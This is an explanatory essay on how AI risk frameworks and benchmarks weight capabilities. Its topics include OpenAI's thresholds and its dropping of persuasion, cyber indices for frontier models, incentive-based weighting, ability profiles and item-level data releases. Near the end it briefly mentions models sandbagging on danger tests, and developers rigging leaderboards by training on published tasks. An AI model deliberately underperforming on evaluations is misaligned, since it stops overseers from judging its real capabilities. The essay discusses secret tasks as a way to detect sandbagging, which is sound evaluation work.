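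OpenAI requires a danger to be measurable, which is understandable because a threshold nobody can test is of little use. This also means the available tests help determine which dangers get thresholds. If hacking is easier to test for than manipulation, it is more likely to qualify, even if manipulation would do more harm.

Within a category, OpenAI doesn't average a model's abilities, so weakness at one doesn't cancel strength at another. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of two, if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

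In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its work, partly because of early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold and partly because of a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused some training for two weeks and planned to revise its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so.

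### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. It defined the Critical level of persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives two reasons for handling the risks of AI persuasion outside the framework. Many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, such as ways to show where a piece of content came from, and the risks didn't fit the framework's criteria for severe harm. OpenAI said it would use other measures, including rules for how its models behave, limits on using them for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

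Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out this removal, although several people praised other parts of the update. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion was no longer even a research category. He agreed that society needs to respond to many aspects of persuasion but thought OpenAI should still track it.

OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons strengthens that objection. The company says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, yet it kept nuclear risks as a research category. It could have kept persuasion as a research category too while working out how to measure it.

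The argument about severity is partly factual. A model at the old Critical level could presumably persuade people to do things that would kill thousands, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Evidence could help determine whether such a model is likely and whether monitoring would catch a persuasion campaign in time.

But the definition also contains a value choice, because it measures harm in deaths, injuries and dollars. A deceptive campaign that swung an election might kill nobody and cause no measurable financial damage. People who think honest elections matter in themselves would want to count that harm, while those who want to reserve a safety framework for mass casualties would leave it out, and could reasonably worry that a longer list would spread the company's attention too thinly. Google DeepMind weighed these considerations differently from OpenAI, adding its threshold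 for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI's decision.

OpenAI brought manipulation back into its official documents because of the law. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with the EU code and a Californian law. The framework covers all four of the code's risks, including harmful manipulation, and sets a much lower threshold for severity, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

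The new document has three tiers of risk each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Because of the law, manipulation is back on the list too, but it has no tiers or threshold. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Monitoring can show how people actually use a model, which a laboratory test of persuasion may predict poorly, but it can't help the company decide whether to release the model.

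### Two skills in one cyber score

A score for a single danger has its own task mix. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a leap both in finding software flaws and in turning known flaws into working attacks. To check this, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber version of its capabilities index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

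Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws, and only one is explicitly about defence. Some of the weighting comes from how testers organise their results. The British government's AI Security Institute sorts one set of security challenges into four difficulty levels, and each level enters the index as a separate benchmark.

The choice of benchmarks had already confused the debate. Early comparisons found Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 about equal, partly because many tests were nearly too easy for both and partly because some testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview. Harder exploitation tests then revealed a large gap.

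Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it looked at real software. At 21 notable organisations that used Mythos Preview, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using AI, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but that its lead in finding them was uncertain, although it seemed to raise fewer false alarms and to judge better which flaws were serious.

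If Mythos Preview were exactly on trend at finding flaws, an index that weighted the two skills equally would put it roughly three and a half months ahead instead of seven. The same model would then look more like a modest improvement than the leap Anthropic described.

An index that gives more weight to exploiting software flaws than to finding them can be as useful as one that weights the two equally. An attacker needs both skills, so the weaker one limits what the attacker can do. Suppose an older model finds 80% of the flaws in a program and can exploit 10% of those it finds, while a newer model also finds 80% but can exploit 60%. The average of the two skills rises from 45% to 70%, but the share of all flaws that the model can find and exploit rises sixfold, from 8% to 48%. If earlier models were already good at finding flaws, as Epoch AI believes, then an index made up mostly of exploitation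 tests gives a regulator a fairly good warning. A company securing its own software would care more about how many real flaws a model finds for a given amount of money, which such an index barely measures.

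## Can the weights be chosen openly, or avoided?

A regulator and a company securing its own software want different things from a cyber index, so no single set of weights suits both. A general test has many more kinds of user. Its maker could derive the weights from stated assumptions that people can dispute, or report each ability separately instead of averaging them. Easier steps include publishing the weights behind an existing score.

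### Weights that allow for how developers react

Developers work on what raises their scores, so weights affect what future models can do as well as how current ones rank. Haupt and colleagues treat this as a game in which a benchmark designer announces the weights, a developer decides how much effort to put into each task, and society benefits from whatever improves.

Suppose the test has only one task. Four quantities matter:

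- The welfare weight $w$ is how much society values a one-point improvement.
- The improvability $x$ is high if the developer can raise the result cheaply.
- The noise $s$ is how much the result varies when the effort stays the same, since training runs can go wrong by bad luck.
- The risk aversion $r$ is how much the developer dislikes gambling on an uncertain result.

The designer chooses $v$, the weight of the task in the published score, so each point is worth $v$ to the developer. Improving the result by $g$ points costs $g^2/2x$, which means that each further point costs more than the last. The developer stops when the next point would cost as much as it earns, at $g = xv$. By then the work has cost $xv^2/2$. The gamble costs the developer another $rsv^2/2$, because a higher weight makes bad luck more expensive. Society's net benefit, counting the developer's costs, is

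$$wxv - \tfrac{1}{2}xv^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}rsv^2$$

This is largest where its slope is zero, at $wx - xv - rsv = 0$, so the best weight is

$$v = \frac{xw}{x + rs}$$

The table applies the formula to two tasks, with $w$ and $r$ both equal to 1.

| Task | $x$ | $s$ | Best weight | Net benefit at the best weight | Net benefit at a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap to improve, steady results | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
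| Costly to improve, erratic results | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.5 |

Society values the two tasks equally, but the first gets four times the weight. Giving the second task a weight of 1 does more harm than good, because the developer takes on more risk than the improvement is worth. If the developer didn't mind risk, $r$ would be 0 and the formula would give both tasks their full welfare weight.

With many tasks, one kind of training can improve several results at once. Haupt and colleagues use a table of numbers, $M$, for how much extra weight on each task raises the result on every task. Another table, $\Sigma$, holds the noise, and $w$ and $v$ become lists. The rule is then

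$$v^* = (M + r\Sigma)^{-1} M w$$

Under this rule, a task that nobody values can get a positive weight. Suppose society values coding but not logic puzzles, and the same training helps with both. If $M$ is 2 for each task's effect on itself and 1 for its effect on the other, and the noise and risk aversion are both 1, coding gets a weight of 0.625 and puzzles get 0.125. The puzzles provide a second measurement of the same effort, which makes the developer's reward less risky.

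Haupt and colleagues also consider two developers competing for a prize. The rule has the same form, but a constant that depends on the contest replaces $r$. If the prize is large enough, that constant is negative, and the formula gives noisy tasks more weight rather than less. The right weights therefore depend on how developers compete, which a benchmark designer may not know.

The formula can also shrink a strong moral preference. In the earlier example, a hospital held that a success in care coordination mattered ten times as much as one in programming. If care coordination resembled the second task in the table and programming the first, their weights would be 2 and 0.8, a ratio of only 2.5.

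Giving less weight to skills that are hard to improve might be sensible for a leaderboard meant to steer investment, but it would be a mistake when setting a danger threshold. A regulator wants to know how skilled the model already is, and a skill at building weapons is no less dangerous because it is expensive to train.

### An audit of existing questions

Haupt and colleagues then audited OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice tests that covers general knowledge, science, common sense and mathematics. They estimated welfare, improvability and noise separately but haven't yet combined the estimates into recommended weights, which would require choosing a value for $r$.

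For welfare, the researchers used WorkBank, the survey of 1,500 workers that JobBench is based on. The survey also asked them how much human involvement they wanted to keep in each task. Claude Opus 4.5 listed the five work activities that each test question relied on most, and the researchers scored the question by workers' attitudes to those activities. The first activity had full weight, the second had half, the third had a third, and so on.

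Few questions matched what workers wanted. When the researchers imagined AI doing the work alone, only 6% of the weight fell on activities where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as a partner. Between 27% and 29% fell on activities where they wanted little or no AI. Mathematics questions did especially badly. For each of the 52 in the set of 317, some general-knowledge question was at least as good on both welfare measures and better on one.

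This doesn't show that benchmarks should drop mathematics. Training on mathematics may improve reasoning in other work. $M$ is supposed to capture such effects, but the audit scored each question on its own.

To measure improvability, the researchers compared versions of a small language model from the EvoLM collection. The versions differed in how much text they were first trained on (pretraining), how many worked examples they were then trained on (fine-tuning), and how much reinforcement learning they received. Fine-tuning took the fewest resources to improve performance on 50.3% of questions, reinforcement learning on 35.4% and pretraining on 14.3%. Questions that depended on pretraining typically took 29 times as many resources to improve as those that responded best to fine-tuning. A benchmark that weights questions equally may therefore lead developers to focus on what fine-tuning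 can improve.

These cost estimates are unreliable, however. EvoLM's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used only mathematical data. The audit estimates that a 10% improvement on a question about dog tricks would cost $385, but that is the price of more mathematics examples, and a developer who wanted better answers about dogs would buy different ones. In the ranking of questions from cheapest to most expensive to improve, the 95% interval for this one runs from 194th to 13,373rd.

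To measure noise, the researchers used PolyPythias, in which the same small model was trained repeatedly from different random starting points. After adjusting for difficulty, they found about three times as much noise in HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, as in MMLU. HellaSwag's makers chose wrong answers that would look plausible to weak models, so small differences in training could change which answer a model picked.

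Haupt and colleagues accept that $w$ is a moral input that their mathematics can't determine. They chose to favour workers, and say that workers' preferences leave out consumers, students, scientists and effects on safety. Their models are also far smaller than the leading models.

The welfare scores also depend on which model is the judge and how each question's activities are weighted. When GPT-5.2 replaced Claude as the judge, the new ranking of questions correlated with the old one at only 0.67 for AI working alone and 0.50 for AI working with people. Counting a question's five activities equally lowered the correlation for AI working alone to 0.33. The audit was meant to improve on equal weights, but its results depend heavily on whether the activities are weighted equally. The result on mathematics is more robust, since it held on a subset of 28 questions when either of two people did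 the labelling.

### Reporting a profile instead of a total

For some pairs of abilities, no weights produce a good summary. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, prove that if two tests have a correlation of $\rho$, no total with positive weights can correlate above $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with both. Among 188 models, many of them well known, the correlation between MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and MuSR, a reasoning test, was −0.64, so the limit was 0.42. Across all 4,576 models on the same leaderboard, the correlation was about 0.5, which gives a limit of 0.87. A total can therefore describe a whole leaderboard fairly well and still be a poor guide to the models that people consider.

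Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, avoid the total. Their method, ADeLe, uses 18 rubrics to rate what a question demands. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above". As a rule of thumb, about one person in 1,000 should be able to answer a level-4 question, and a tenth as many people should manage each further level. Nobody has yet calibrated the levels on real people, so equal steps between them are still an aspiration.

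GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with a human consensus on a sample. The researchers then tested 15 language models and gave each a profile of 18 numbers, one for each scale. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that demand no more on any other scale.

A profile can explain results that an average hides. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 13.3% on the harder version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. The average, 52%, is far from both scores. The model's ability level was 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question requires about level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning, while the harder olympiad problems require around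 4 and sometimes 5.

The ratings also show that test-makers can give weight to the wrong ability by accident. A civil service exam claimed to measure logical reasoning, but its questions differed mainly in how much knowledge they required. Anyone who gave it 20% of an index to represent logic would mostly have been rewarding knowledge. None of the 20 benchmarks measured everything it claimed to and nothing else.

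To test the ratings, Zhou and colleagues used them to predict which questions each model would get right. They scored each predictor by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The ratings scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict directly from the question's text did about as well on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on new ones, and fell further behind on new benchmarks.

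A regulator could use this to rate the steps of a cyberattack and predict which ones a model could complete, without deciding how much hacking counts in a general score. But a predictor that scores 0.75 puts one pair in four in the wrong order. That accuracy is enough to help choose which models to test, but not to declare a model safe. The collection also has very few good questions at level 5 or above, where many dangerous tasks probably belong. And the first version predates today's models and agents, so its profiles are out of date even if the method is sound.

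### Do the rubrics bring the choice back?

Zhou and colleagues still had to choose the 18 rubrics. They looked for abilities that were general, easy for people to understand, and distinct, meaning that a task could demand a lot of one and little of another. They call the catalogue "not definitive". It leaves out vision and robotics, only partly covers navigation, and has no scales for safety or fairness.

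In an essay about the method, the ADeLe Team reply that the initial choice is "not that relevant" as long as researchers check how well the scales predict real results. This check can identify a useless scale, but it can reveal a missing one only if the test contains tasks that need it. The researchers excluded tasks with long answers or several valid ones because these are hard to mark automatically. Care coordination tasks have both features, so a scale for care coordination might look useless because almost nothing in the collection required it.

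A profile still removes much of the problem. Adding a second coding test to an average reduces the weight of every other test, but adding a scale to a profile doesn't change the other scores. People who disagree about what matters can read the same profile and draw their own conclusions. Whoever chooses the rubrics decides what those readers can see, but this is less power than deciding how much each ability counts.

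Separate scores are less clear than a single total. A buyer comparing two models on 18 scores has to weigh them somehow, and may do it carelessly. A regulator can avoid adding the scores up by setting separate thresholds, as developers already do for different dangers. It can also set thresholds for particular combinations, such as high scores in both planning and technical knowledge.

### Publishing the weights

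Companies that prefer a single number could at least say what goes into it, as Artificial Analysis already does by publishing its weights. Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators would record and justify their assumptions, including statistical ones. Averaging, for example, assumes that every question is equally informative about ability. Item response theory allows some questions to be more informative than others, so two models with the same number of correct answers can get different ability estimates.

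Publishing the weights behind a threshold would mainly help outsiders. Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on whether overall progress has doubled. If the company published how many of its benchmarks cover coding and how strongly they affect its index, people could judge whether a ratio of 2 reflected faster progress in general or mostly in coding. The company's decision might not change, but critics would be better able to tell which part of it to challenge.

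Publishing the weights hardly reduces clarity and doesn't reveal any test questions. It also lets developers see which tests count most toward the overall score. The incentive to improve on those tests is good if the weights reflect what people want, but bad if they only reflect which tests were available.

### Trying many weights

Test-makers can also recalculate a ranking under many different weights. Sha and Zhao did this 10,000 times for the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six benchmarks. The top model changed in 38% of the trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics.

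This is consistent with the finding that reweighting changes little when scores rise together. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that ranked models almost exactly as another of the six tests did, only about 3% of pairs of models changed order. But the leader fell to fourth, and 1,477 of the 4,576 models moved by more than 100 places. In a list that long, a small change in score can move a model past many others with nearly the same score.

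*BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking work, gives a more reassuring example. Its makers changed the weights of their marking criteria in several ways, such as tripling one category at a time. GPT-5.4 came first every time, and no model moved more than one place. Here too, at most about 3% of pairs changed order, so overall agreement was about the same in both cases, but a buyer looking for the best model could rely only on this ranking. Test-makers should report both the overall agreement and any changes at the point in the ranking where people will make a decision.

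A regulator can apply a threshold without anyone settling the exact weights. In the earlier example, the regulator requires safeguards at a combined score of 70, and the newer model scored 74 when coding had 70% of the weight but 66 when it had 30%. If people agree only that coding's share should be between 30% and 70%, the regulator could require safeguards whenever any weighting in that range gives a score of at least 70. The newer model would then need safeguards, and the older one, which never scores above 54, wouldn't.

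Such a rule would cause more false alarms, and a range is harder to explain than a single number. Someone also has to decide which weights are reasonable. In Sha and Zhao's trials, the leader changed 12% of the time when the weights stayed close to equal and 63% of the time when they varied widely. Still, people who would never agree on a weight may well agree on a range. Sha and Zhao's results also suggest that a sensitivity analysis should include leaving tests out, since the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights did.

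### Releasing every answer

The most open approach is to publish every question, every model's answer and every score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that this should be normal practice. The researchers behind it built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers by 444 models to over 160,000 questions. With such data, a hospital could weight individual questions itself instead of accepting someone else's categories.

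The data can also expose tests that measure the wrong thing. One set of bAbI questions is supposed to test simple deduction. For example, a model is told that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of mice, and must work out which animal Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the questions by which models got them right, and the groups largely matched the answers. Nearly all the questions with the answer "wolf" fell into one group, and all those with the answer "sheep" fell into another. Some models may have tended to answer that animals are afraid of wolves. No choice of weights for the whole test would have revealed this.

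For a threshold decision, individual answers would show why a model fell short. A model that can't write a working attack and one that writes it but formats the answer wrongly both get zero on a hacking test, but the second may need safeguards.

The main drawback is that developers can train on published questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place, assuming that training on a task makes the model the best at it and doesn't affect its results on other tasks. On a leaderboard of 24 reasoning tasks, the median model needed 13 if the ranking used average scores, and 22 if it used win rates. On MMLU's 57 subjects, the figures were 16 and 44.5. An average counts the full size of each gain, so huge gains on a few tasks can make up for mediocre results elsewhere.

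Win rates are harder to rig because they ignore margins, but they depend on a model's rivals, so they are unsuitable for a fixed danger threshold. Keeping some tasks secret is more promising. If only 12 of the 24 reasoning tasks were public, the median model couldn't reach first place on average scores by training on those alone. Secret tasks could also help expose sandbagging on danger tests, by showing whether a model that fails the published questions also fails ones its developer has never seen.

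The position paper suggests three safeguards: withholding some questions, giving access only to verified researchers, and releasing data after a delay. It acknowledges that nobody has yet established how well they work. For tests of weapons knowledge, verified access is probably the most a developer should offer.
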